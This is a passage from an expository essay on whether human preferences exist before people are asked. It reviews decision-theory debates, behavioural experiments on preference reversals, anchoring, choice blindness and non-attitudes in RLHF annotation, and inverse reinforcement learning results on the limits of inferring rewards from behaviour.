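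Sometimes a person can avoid the problem by dividing the decision into reversible steps. Ullmann-Margalit mentions a couple who live together before they marry, and an academic who teaches abroad for a term, then perhaps a year, before accepting a permanent post there. By then the decision may have become an ordinary one. Some decisions, such as having a child, cannot be divided in this way.

Even if Paul's argument succeeds, it is about what the chooser herself can work out, so it gives an outsider no reason to stop predicting. Demographers forecast births with some success, and a friend may be sure that a couple will have children long before they decide.

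### Whether deliberation rules out self-prediction

Some philosophers hold that the chooser, unlike an observer, cannot predict her choice while she is still making it. Isaac Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Frederic Schick argued in *Self-Knowledge, Uncertainty, and Choice* (1979) that someone who knew all her own beliefs and desires could infer what she was going to choose, and would then have nothing left to decide. On his view, a person who is still choosing must be ignorant of something about herself.

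Levi counts a job as an option for the job-seeker only if, as far as she knows, she might take it. Suppose she is certain of her preferences and certain that she will choose rationally. She then knows that she will not take job C, since A beats it at every weight she might have, so C is not an option. The same reasoning removes every job that it would be irrational to take. She was supposed to use the rules of rational choice to decide which jobs to reject, but now there are none left to reject. Levi concluded that a person who is deliberating cannot assume that she will choose rationally. He went on to argue that she should not assign any probabilities to her own options.

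The further conclusion relies partly on an argument about bets. Philosophers often measure someone's confidence by the bets she would accept. If the job-seeker thinks there is a 60% chance that she will take job A, she should pay up to £60 for a ticket that pays £100 if she does. But the ticket gives her a reason to take job A. If she finds the jobs almost equally good, she might pay £90, take job A and make a £10 profit. The price she would pay therefore reflects how much she minds taking A, not how likely she thought she was to take it.

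Wlodek Rabinowicz examined these arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. The betting argument seems to show only that bets are a bad way to measure this kind of confidence. A cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea, but the tea had a temperature beforehand. Levi and the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn also argued that such probabilities would be useless to the chooser. These probabilities may not help the job-seeker choose the job, but she could use them to tell her landlord how likely she is to move out.

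Levi's point about options is more persuasive if she is *certain* what she will do, because continuing to deliberate then seems odd. It is much weaker if she only thinks she will probably take the safer job, as she has before. She can think this and keep weighing the two jobs, provided she does not treat the prediction as a reason to take the safer one.

Even if Levi and Schick were right, that would not make claim 2 true. Their thesis is about the person who is deliberating, and it helps to explain why a choice feels open to her. Someone else could still write down a correct prediction of her choice and seal it in an envelope. If she reads the prediction before she decides, she may do the opposite out of spite, but the predictor can avoid that by keeping the envelope shut.

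### Centaur

Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur, a single general model, to predict human choices, and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They collected data from 160 psychological experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. The experiments included gambling tasks, memory tests and games in which people learn by trial and error which option pays best. The researchers then added a small set of parameters to Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 and trained them to predict each choice from the instructions and everything earlier in the session.

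The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data it had not seen. It predicted their choices better than the original Llama model did. In all but one of the experiments compared, it also did better than models that psychologists had designed for those tasks. The average scores correspond to a probability of about 64% for the choice the participant made, against about 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure, and in some kinds of task missing from its training data.

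Critics doubt that Centaur works as the human mind does. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall strings of up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from several tasks or replaced them with misleading ones, and found that Centaur often still predicted the participants' answers well. This suggests that it relies partly on patterns in people's earlier answers and not on understanding the task. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur carry out whole experiments without a real participant's previous choices to guide it, and its behaviour diverged from people's.

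These criticisms matter if Centaur is supposed to be a theory of the mind, but much less if the question is whether anyone can predict choices, since a model that relies on shortcuts can still predict them. The results are still only limited evidence against claim 2. A probability of 64% leaves considerable uncertainty, and most of the experiments involved small stakes and a clear aim, such as winning points. Centaur's average scores also do not show whether people without settled preferences are harder to predict. To test claim 2 properly, someone would have to separate these participants from those with settled preferences and compare how predictable the two groups' choices were.

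A successful prediction also doesn't reveal a utility function. A program might correctly give the job-seeker an 80% chance of taking job A based only on the fact that A's letter came first. An economist who read this as a preference would give job A the higher utility, but if job B's letter had come first, the same program would have predicted B.

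## Experiments on whether preferences exist before people are asked

Correctly predicting a person's choice does not establish whether they had a preference, but psychologists and economists have devised more direct tests. If a person has a ranking before anyone asks about it, two ways of asking should produce the same ranking, apart from occasional errors. Seeing an irrelevant number should not change the ranking, and the person should notice when someone else misreports it.

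### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked students to compare bets in two ways. In one pair, a safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while a long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

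In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. A student who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But when students had chosen the safe bet, they usually asked more for the long shot, and 127 of the students did so every time.

In the second experiment, students named the most they would pay for each bet, which reduced their tendency to overprice long shots. In the third, students made each choice and named each price three times, then played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. The percentages below are shares of the times students chose the bet in question.

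| Experiment | Students analysed | Price they named | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling price, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying price, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling price, real money | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness alone cannot explain these figures. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which each person has one true ranking but sometimes makes mistakes when choosing or pricing. No error rates reproduce the data, and the closest version of the model implies that the two kinds of reversal are equally common. Indifference does not explain the figures either, since students in the first experiment rated their preferences just as strong when they later reversed them as when they did not.

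Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. When people choose between bets, they don't have this starting point, and the chance of winning matters more. After the third experiment, they interviewed eleven students who had reversed their preferences and urged them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after the experimenter described how he could use their answers as a money pump. The other two insisted that their original answers expressed how they felt.

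The effect has replicated well. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit it. They paid participants according to their decisions and still found the effect.

An unsettled weight could produce such a reversal. Suppose the job-seeker's weight on pay is only as definite as "between 0.5 and 0.7". If a friend asks her to choose, she may think of her evenings and use a weight of 0.5, which puts job B ahead by 6.0 to 5.5. If the friend asks what each job is worth to her in pounds, she is thinking about money and may use 0.6, which puts job A ahead by 6.0 to 5.6.

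But someone with a settled weight of 0.5 who is bad at pricing things would give the same answers. The experiments show that choices and prices do not both accurately reflect a single ranking, but they don't show whether one of them does. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* reports that people are quite regular within each task, although the two tasks seem to involve very different mental processes. This makes it hard to say which task measures what people really want.

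### Arbitrary prices in an orderly pattern

The most people will pay for something can depend on things even less relevant than the wording of a question. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. A random procedure determined whether they actually bought something, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

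Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and similarly large majorities valued the better wine above the ordinary one. They seem to have known which product they preferred without knowing how much either was worth to them.

To rule out the possibility that the students did not know enough about the products, Ariely and colleagues used something people could sample in full, an unpleasant high-pitched noise. They played 30 seconds of it to 132 people and asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing the noise for various lengths of time. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for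 60 cents, and the gap did not shrink over nine rounds. Within each group the prices looked sensible. Across all participants, people wanted more for longer noises, about 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute.

A further experiment with 90 students again used social security numbers, but with much longer noises. Students with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average to listen, and the rest asked for $3.55. At the end, the students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Their social security numbers had no detectable effect on this ranking. The arbitrary number had changed how much money they wanted for putting up with the noise, but apparently not how annoying they found it.

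First answers also seem to act as precedents. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises and considered 10, 50 and 90 cents in either rising or falling order. By the third noise everyone had seen all three amounts, but those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, while those who had started at 10 asked for 45.

If Ariely and colleagues are right, consistent choices are weak evidence that a preference existed before the person was asked. Someone who says she would pay $25 for an ordinary wine will say she would pay at least as much for a rare one, because she remembers her first answer. She can satisfy Samuelson's consistency condition from then on even if chance determined that answer.

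Attempts to replicate the anchoring effect have had mixed results, which Yoon, Fong and Dimoka review in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019). A Swedish team found the effect for five of six products in 2010. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis and two colleagues later failed to replicate the effect with unpleasant noises.

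Yoon and colleagues tried to find out why earlier results conflicted. They varied whether the number came from a social security card or a random draw, and whether students took part in a classroom or a laboratory. Neither difference explained the conflict, but their experiments showed strong effects, near the middle of the range that earlier studies reported.

Psychologists call such effects *anchoring* and have also studied them in many tasks that don't involve preferences, such as guessing the length of a river. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, finds a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. But *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version, reports smaller or no effects when the anchor is a random number, when people have incentives to answer well, and when they know the subject. The original product experiment used a more or less random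 number and real incentives, so its threefold differences are probably larger than one should expect elsewhere. There is fairly good evidence that irrelevant numbers can shift what people will pay for products, but the evidence from experiments with noises is much weaker.

### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when someone misreports their choice. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had not chosen, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, many people justified a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

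People notice swaps more often when the subject matters to them. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that participants detected between a third and a half of the swaps when experimenters reversed their answers to moral questions.

Wu also ran the experiment on the kind of task that supplies data for RLHF. He recruited fifty people online, and each chose the better of two chatbot answers in twenty trials. In four of these trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. The participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person had chosen an explanation that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

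This probably understates how much people noticed. Two language models did the coding, and they counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly said that the answer on the page was the wrong one. Some people didn't object to the swap but wrote justifications that fitted their original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation during or after the task.

The experiment also does not show that 91% of such labels are wrong. Nobody swaps the answers in ordinary annotation, and each participant had already made a choice before the swap. A person may firmly prefer one of two answers and forget ten seconds later which one she picked, if it was one choice in a long series. However, the explanation she writes afterwards is poor evidence of why she chose as she did.

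Wu cites more direct evidence on whether the preference already existed. In work by Johansson and colleagues (2014), swapping the faces made people more likely to later choose one they had originally rejected. Political attitudes and voting intentions can shift in the same way. If a false report of someone's preference can become her preference, the original can't have been very firm.

### Choices that change preferences

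In 1956, Jack Brehm tested whether a person's own choice could have a similar effect. He had 225 female students rate eight household products, such as a toaster and a radio. Each student then chose one of two products to take home and rated all eight again. The students tended to raise their rating of the chosen product and lower their rating of the rejected one, especially when their first ratings of the two were close. Psychologists attributed this to dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something attractive.

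For half a century, most psychologists took such results as evidence that choosing changes what people like. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same pattern can appear when people's preferences stay the same. Suppose a student's true rating would be 6 for the toaster and 4 for the radio, but she first rates both at 5. She takes the toaster because she likes it more, which reveals a preference that her first ratings missed. Her second ratings happen to be accurate, so the toaster goes up by one point and the radio goes down by one.

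Chen and Risen proved that this happens on average whenever ratings are imperfect and people's choices partly follow their preferences. They also had some people rank pictures twice *before* choosing between two of them. The pictures these people later chose had already moved up between the two rankings, before the choice could have had any effect.

Researchers have since corrected for this. One method subtracts the change in ratings found in a group that chooses only after all the ratings are done. Tali Sharot and colleagues used another method in 2010. They had people make a supposed choice between holiday destinations they could not see, then told them which one they had picked. Participants later rated that destination higher, and their tastes could not explain the rise because they could not have guided the choice. In 2021 Hagit Enisman, Hilla Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman combined 43 experiments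 that used such corrections and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

So choosing changes preferences by a moderate amount. That gives some support to Nozick's idea that people settle a weight as they decide, although rationalisation would explain it equally well. It does not show that people had no preference before they chose. A student's liking for the toaster may rise from 6 to 6.5 once the student has carried it home, but the preference must already have existed in order to change.

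### Letting people decline to rank

The experiments described so far all required an answer, so even people without a ranking had to give one. Some economists have instead offered participants an alternative to answering, which the table of predictions above suggests an observer should do.

Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer (2006) gave people choices between lotteries and certain payments, and let them pay a small amount to postpone a decision. Someone who has ranked the options, or finds them equally good, normally has no reason to pay for the delay. Enough people paid that Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded preferences were significantly incomplete. As in Kreps's model, however, people with complete rankings would also pay to wait if they expected to learn how they will feel about risk next week.

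In an experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019), people chose between a bet with unknown odds and a bet with known odds, or let a chance device choose for them. The known odds improved step by step down a list, which in effect repeated the small improvement test many times. Many participants left several neighbouring decisions to chance, which they would have no reason to do if they were merely indifferent between the bets.

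Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) asked people to choose between the same lotteries three times in a row, after telling them that the questions would repeat. The repeats came seconds apart, too soon for people to forget their answers, yet 71% of participants changed at least one. Almost all the changes were on hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. In another part of the experiment, 29% paid at least once for a coin toss to decide for them.

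A person with a complete ranking could also do this if she likes mixing. She may rank a 50–50 mixture of two lotteries above either one, much as an investor divides her money between two funds, or she may want to avoid blaming herself for the outcome. Cettolin and Riedl recognise the same difficulty, and neither experiment fully separates a gap in someone's preferences from a preference for tossing a coin.

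In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people say that they could not rank two gambles. They then used everyone's answers to estimate each person's preferences and paid each person according to that estimate, so people had a reason to report their preferences accurately, including any gaps. About 40% of participants reported gaps, though not often. The gaps were about as common when the gambles had known probabilities as when they did not, so Nielsen and Rigotti attribute them more to tastes than to beliefs. When they forced people to choose, they saw more inconsistencies and reversals. Counting indirect signs like these, they estimate that up to 98% of participants had some gap.

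The choice between 40% and 98% depends on whether one trusts people to recognise gaps in their own preferences. The lower figure is safer, since an inconsistent answer may just be a mistake. But it comes from gambles for small sums of money, which are easier to compare than most things people have to choose between.

### The discovered preference hypothesis

In 1996 Plott proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to find out what they are. He had helped to establish that preference reversals were real, but he did not think they showed that people lack preferences. On his view, people first respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task, and psychologists mostly study them at this stage. With experience their choices come to reflect what they want, and eventually people also take into account that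 others are behaving rationally.

Several experiments support him. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran a money pump on people who reversed their preferences, and most stopped reversing after losing money a few times. James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that the usual lopsided pattern of reversals largely disappeared when people bid for bets in repeated auctions. In Kim and Hoffman's *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, people watched the lotteries play out before deciding. This made the usual reversals less common, but they still outnumbered the opposite kind.

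John List found evidence outside the laboratory, at a sports-card fair. He gave people one of two collectables of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If owning the item made no difference, about half should have wanted to swap. Fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors swapped, but nearly half of the professional dealers did.

Markets may also create agreement without revealing preferences that people already had. Ariely and colleagues ran one of their noise experiments as an auction, with 53 students bidding in groups of six to eight for the chance to be paid to listen. The average bid for a minute of noise was 67 cents in groups that had first considered 10 cents, and $2.11 in groups that had first considered a dollar. Over nine rounds, bids within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the two sets of groups did not narrow. An economist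 who saw only one group might have concluded that practice had revealed what the noise was really worth to its members.

Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden describe a similar process, which they call *shaping*. In their repeated auctions, people moved their bids towards the price in the previous round. Discovery and shaping both predict that answers will settle. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to start several groups at different prices. If people are discovering preferences they already had, all the groups should end up giving roughly the same answers.

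The auction result favours shaping, but it depends on the effect of anchors on the price of noises, which others have failed to replicate. The fall in reversals is better established. But the money pump gave people a reason to stop contradicting themselves, and they could do so by changing either their choices or their prices, so their becoming consistent does not show that they found what they had wanted all along.

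Even if Plott is right, his hypothesis covers only options that people can try repeatedly and learn from. A card dealer makes thousands of trades, but most people choose a career or a treatment for a serious illness only a few times and never see how the alternative would have gone.

### Ratings that express no opinion

The political scientist Philip Converse compared what the same Americans told interviewers over several years and found that on some issues their earlier answers hardly predicted their later ones. He concluded in 1964 that many people had no opinion on these issues and answered more or less at random, perhaps to be polite or to avoid seeming ignorant. These answers became known as *non-attitudes*. In an American survey from around 1980, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist.

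Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that badly worded questions could produce the same instability in people with firm opinions. As in the dispute about Brehm's experiment, researchers can mistake an effect of poor measurement for a fact about the mind.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the ratings used in RLHF contain non-attitudes too. They divide annotators' responses into four categories:

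- *Non-attitude.* The annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
- *Constructed preference.* She puts a judgement together from whatever stands out at the time. Someone gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive.
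- *Measurement artifact.* The rating reflects a fault in the task or the way she did it. One annotator gave 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt, probably because the first time she had not read it carefully.
- *Genuine preference.* The rating expresses something she values, even if her view is not yet firm.

They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fixing faulty tasks. The further question of how to combine different people's conflicting preferences should arise only when those preferences are genuine.

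Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common inconsistency is by finding pairs of very similar items that the same annotator had rated. They used PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. They found inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

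The second figure is hard to interpret. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of these pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. An annotator who rated that prompt 20 points higher may have been right. The three pairs that they considered equivalent provide a better test. For these, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to one request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another with different technical wording.

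For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases in which an annotator had rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to measurement artifacts and 1 to a genuine but unsettled preference. The 57% attributed to non-attitudes is not an estimate for RLHF ratings in general, because the sample included only cases where annotators had been inconsistent. The classification also involves judgement. They treated the varying scores for a greeting as non-attitudes because they thought nobody could have a real preference about one. But PRISM's participants rated several models' replies side by side, so the same greeting might have received a higher score next to worse replies.

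Inconsistency can matter even if nobody knows its cause. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ordinary random error would not push ratings in one direction. But part of the link may come from the scale, since an annotator who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look both strict and consistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

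The changed verdicts are not necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve models trained on the data. They also found that age, politics and other characteristics did little to predict who would be inconsistent, so developers could not easily screen people in advance. Developers could at least measure how stable the answers are by repeating a small share of the questions.

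### Which preferences exist beforehand

The evidence for stable preferences is strongest when one option is clearly better in ways the person already cares about, or when they have chosen between similar things many times and seen the results. People reliably wanted more money to listen to longer noises, whatever number they had started from, and they rarely changed their minds about lotteries when one was clearly better. An annotator who compares a correct answer with an obviously wrong one probably has a stable preference too.

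People are more likely to construct a preference when asked if the options are close, or if they have to trade very different things against each other, price something they have never bought or sold, or judge something by a standard as open as "harmful" or "helpful". The same person can have a preference already and construct a related answer, like the students who knew which wine they preferred but whose valuation of it depended on an irrelevant number. An observer can therefore rely on the job-seeker's answer when he asks her to compare A+ with A, but he may be helping to produce her answer when he asks her to compare A with B.

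## Inferring preferences that exist but are hidden

Buchanan's claim 3 concerns a utility function that does not exist, but a utility function can be hard to derive even when it exists. Suppose the job-seeker has a complete ranking of everything that might happen to her, and an observer has a record of everything she does. The observer may still be unable to tell what she wants, because her behaviour also depends on how she plans, what she believes and what mistakes she makes.

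### Recovering a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning gives this problem a mathematical form. A person moves through a series of *states*, such as holding a junior post or a senior one. In each state she takes an *action*, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A *reward function* R gives a number to each state, or to each action in each state. Her *policy* is her rule for acting, which specifies what she does in every state, or how often she does each thing if her behaviour varies. If she is perfectly rational, her policy maximises the expected value of

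R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. The observer starts with the policy and looks for the reward function.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. For a finite number of states, let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under her policy, and let Pₐ be the table if she takes some other action a. The long-run values of the states under her policy are V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Her policy is optimal exactly when

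PV ≥ PₐV

holds in every state for every alternative a. In words, what she does leads on average to states at least as valuable as anything else she could do.

If the reward is zero everywhere, V is also zero everywhere, and the condition holds whatever she does. The hypothesis that she cares about nothing therefore fits any behaviour, because no choice could be a mistake.

Ng and Russell excluded such solutions with rules of thumb. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that their method selects a reward function that makes the observed actions better than the next-best ones by a wide margin, and that it favours small rewards in only a few states. These rules produce an answer quickly, but nothing guarantees that a person wants only a few things or that her best option is much better than the others.

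A machine can successfully imitate a skilled pilot using a reward function that does not match the pilot's real aims, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. This mismatch may not matter if engineers only want to copy the pilot, but it matters a great deal if the purpose is to find out what someone wants.

### What more observation can recover

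Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same policy in a single environment. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding 5 to each doesn't change what the person should do. A more serious difficulty is that an observer may be unable to distinguish what the person enjoys from what she puts up with for something later.

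Suppose the job-seeker has started work and stays late on 88% of evenings. Each late evening raises her chance of promotion by one percentage point. Suppose too that she is *noisily rational*, which means that she takes better actions more often but not always. With a standard amount of noise, the share of evenings on which she stays late is

1 / (1 + e^(−D))

where D is how much better staying late is for her than going home. A share of 88% corresponds to D = 2. But D has two parts, the reward of the evening itself and one hundredth of the value of promotion. The table gives three ways to make up the total, and what each implies if the firm halves the effect of late evenings on promotion. For simplicity, it assumes that the value of promotion stays the same.

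| Her reward for a late evening | Value of promotion | Late evenings now | Late evenings after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (she enjoys the work) | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 0 (she does not mind either way) | 200 | 88% | 73% |
| −3 (she dislikes staying) | 500 | 88% | 38% |

No number of evenings under the old rule could tell these explanations apart, but a few months under the new rule probably would.

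Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove in general that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour by a noisily rational person. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the three actions in each state must add up to 1. The other 10 numbers are the long-run values of the states, and the observer can set these to anything and still find a reward function that fits the policy.

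An observer who has seen an agent's behaviour can recover the agent's reward function up to a constant if he also sees how someone with the same reward function behaves under a sufficiently different discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment. If the two environments are too similar, small errors in estimating the agent's policy can become large errors in the reward.

Noise in a person's choices helps an observer infer how much better one action is than another, because a noisily rational person takes slightly worse actions often and much worse ones rarely. A perfectly rational person always takes the best action, so her behaviour in one environment does not reveal how much better it is. However, Amin and Singh showed that observing perfectly rational people in several well-chosen environments can identify the rewards attached to states, apart from their scale and a constant.

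Under these assumptions, behaviour can reveal a hidden reward function, but the observer has to know how the person's rewards lead to her actions, including how noisy her choices are.

### The same behaviour from opposite wants

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They use the term *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into her policy. The planner includes all her reasoning, biases and bad habits, and the observer has to infer it along with her reward function. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, produces her policy.

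Suppose the job-seeker takes job A when job B is also on offer. At least four pairs fit.

| Her planner | Reward for job A | Reward for job B | Job that is better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the job with the highest reward | 6.0 | 5.6 | A |
| Takes the job with the lowest reward | −6.0 | −5.6 | B |
| Takes job A whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Looks only at pay | 5.0 | 6.4 | B |

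The second row reverses every sign in the first. The planner always chooses the option that is worst by its standard, but because the standard is also reversed, she ends up in the same job. In the last row, she makes an ordinary mistake. Her weight on pay is 0.4, so she would be better off in job B, but she overlooked the free time.

Watching her for longer would not remove the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and they prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Asking her does not help either if her answers count as behaviour, because someone who dislikes job A but whose planner reverses everything will also say that she likes it.

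A helper who does not know her reward function can therefore do her a lot of harm. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, and she might value job A at 1 and job B at −1, or the other way round. If the helper picks a job for her, she may lose 2. If he tosses a coin, her expected loss is 1. No policy can do better in the worst case, by an earlier theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues that Armstrong and Mindermann apply. Whatever the helper does, there is a reward function for which the loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

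### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Most people would reject the second and third rows as far-fetched. One might hope to justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data is the likeliest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. They argue as follows:

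1. Running the planner on the reward function produces her policy. A program for any pair that fits therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a program for the pair that ignores rewards. That pair is therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Two minus signs turn any pair into its opposite, so a sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple.
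4. A sensible pair must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are. This information is not in the policy, so the sensible pair is probably longer than the pair that ignores rewards.

Suppose the shortest program for her policy has a million characters, the pair that ignores rewards needs 50 more, and a pair that separates her wants from her mistakes needs 10,000 more. Occam's razor would favour the pair that ignores rewards.

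Another very simple pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Under this pair she looks perfectly rational. Its reward function is a utility function read as a summary of her behaviour, and it is just as useless for advising her.

The fourth step is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support but do not prove. One of their examples is the experiment in which people's social security numbers affected what they would pay. A description of someone's planner must include how strongly such an anchor affects her and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine, not just that anchoring exists. They add that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that one person's view can change with the order of the questions. This makes it plausible that a sensible pair contains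 a lot of information that the policy does not, though nobody has measured how much.

The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct planner and reward function take up a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by assuming a "reasonable" language, one in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but they acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory general definition of one. This seems a minor weakness, since designing a language to favour the right answer would require already knowing it. Measuring programs' running time as well as their length does not solve the problem either.

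The theorem covers only what an observer can infer from behaviour and simplicity, so the job-seeker may still have preferences that others can discover. People often agree in their everyday judgements of what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not get from observation alone.

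Looking inside the planner may also help. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is stronger. Her action is the same in both cases, but someone who could follow her reasoning would know which she wanted. They would first have to know which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob, so even this evidence needs interpretation.

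### Models of human error

The most direct reply to the theorem is to assume a model of the mistakes people make. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman (2016) did this for several kinds of error, including *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. Their method infers a person's preferences and biases together.

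Suppose the job-seeker divides the value of any reward by 1 plus the number of days until she gets it. A film on Friday night is worth 6 to her, and a hike on Saturday, for which she would have to go to bed early, is worth 10. On Monday the film is four days away and the hike five, so they are worth 6/5 = 1.2 and 10/6 = 1.67, and she plans to hike. On Friday night the film is worth 6 and the hike 10/2 = 5, so she watches the film.

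An observer who assumes she is noisily rational will conclude after a year of Fridays that she prefers films, because random mistakes would not all go the same way. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting can combine her plans with her behaviour and conclude that the hike is worth more to her. But he also assumes that the delay distorts her choice on Friday. Someone else could say that she deceives herself on Mondays and finds out on Fridays what she really likes.

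Another approach is to learn the errors from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a program to learn the planner from behaviour in tasks where they knew the reward, and then to use that planner to infer unknown rewards. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties with learning the planner and the reward in separate steps. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes skipping the planner and training a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, again using tasks where someone can supply the correct reward.

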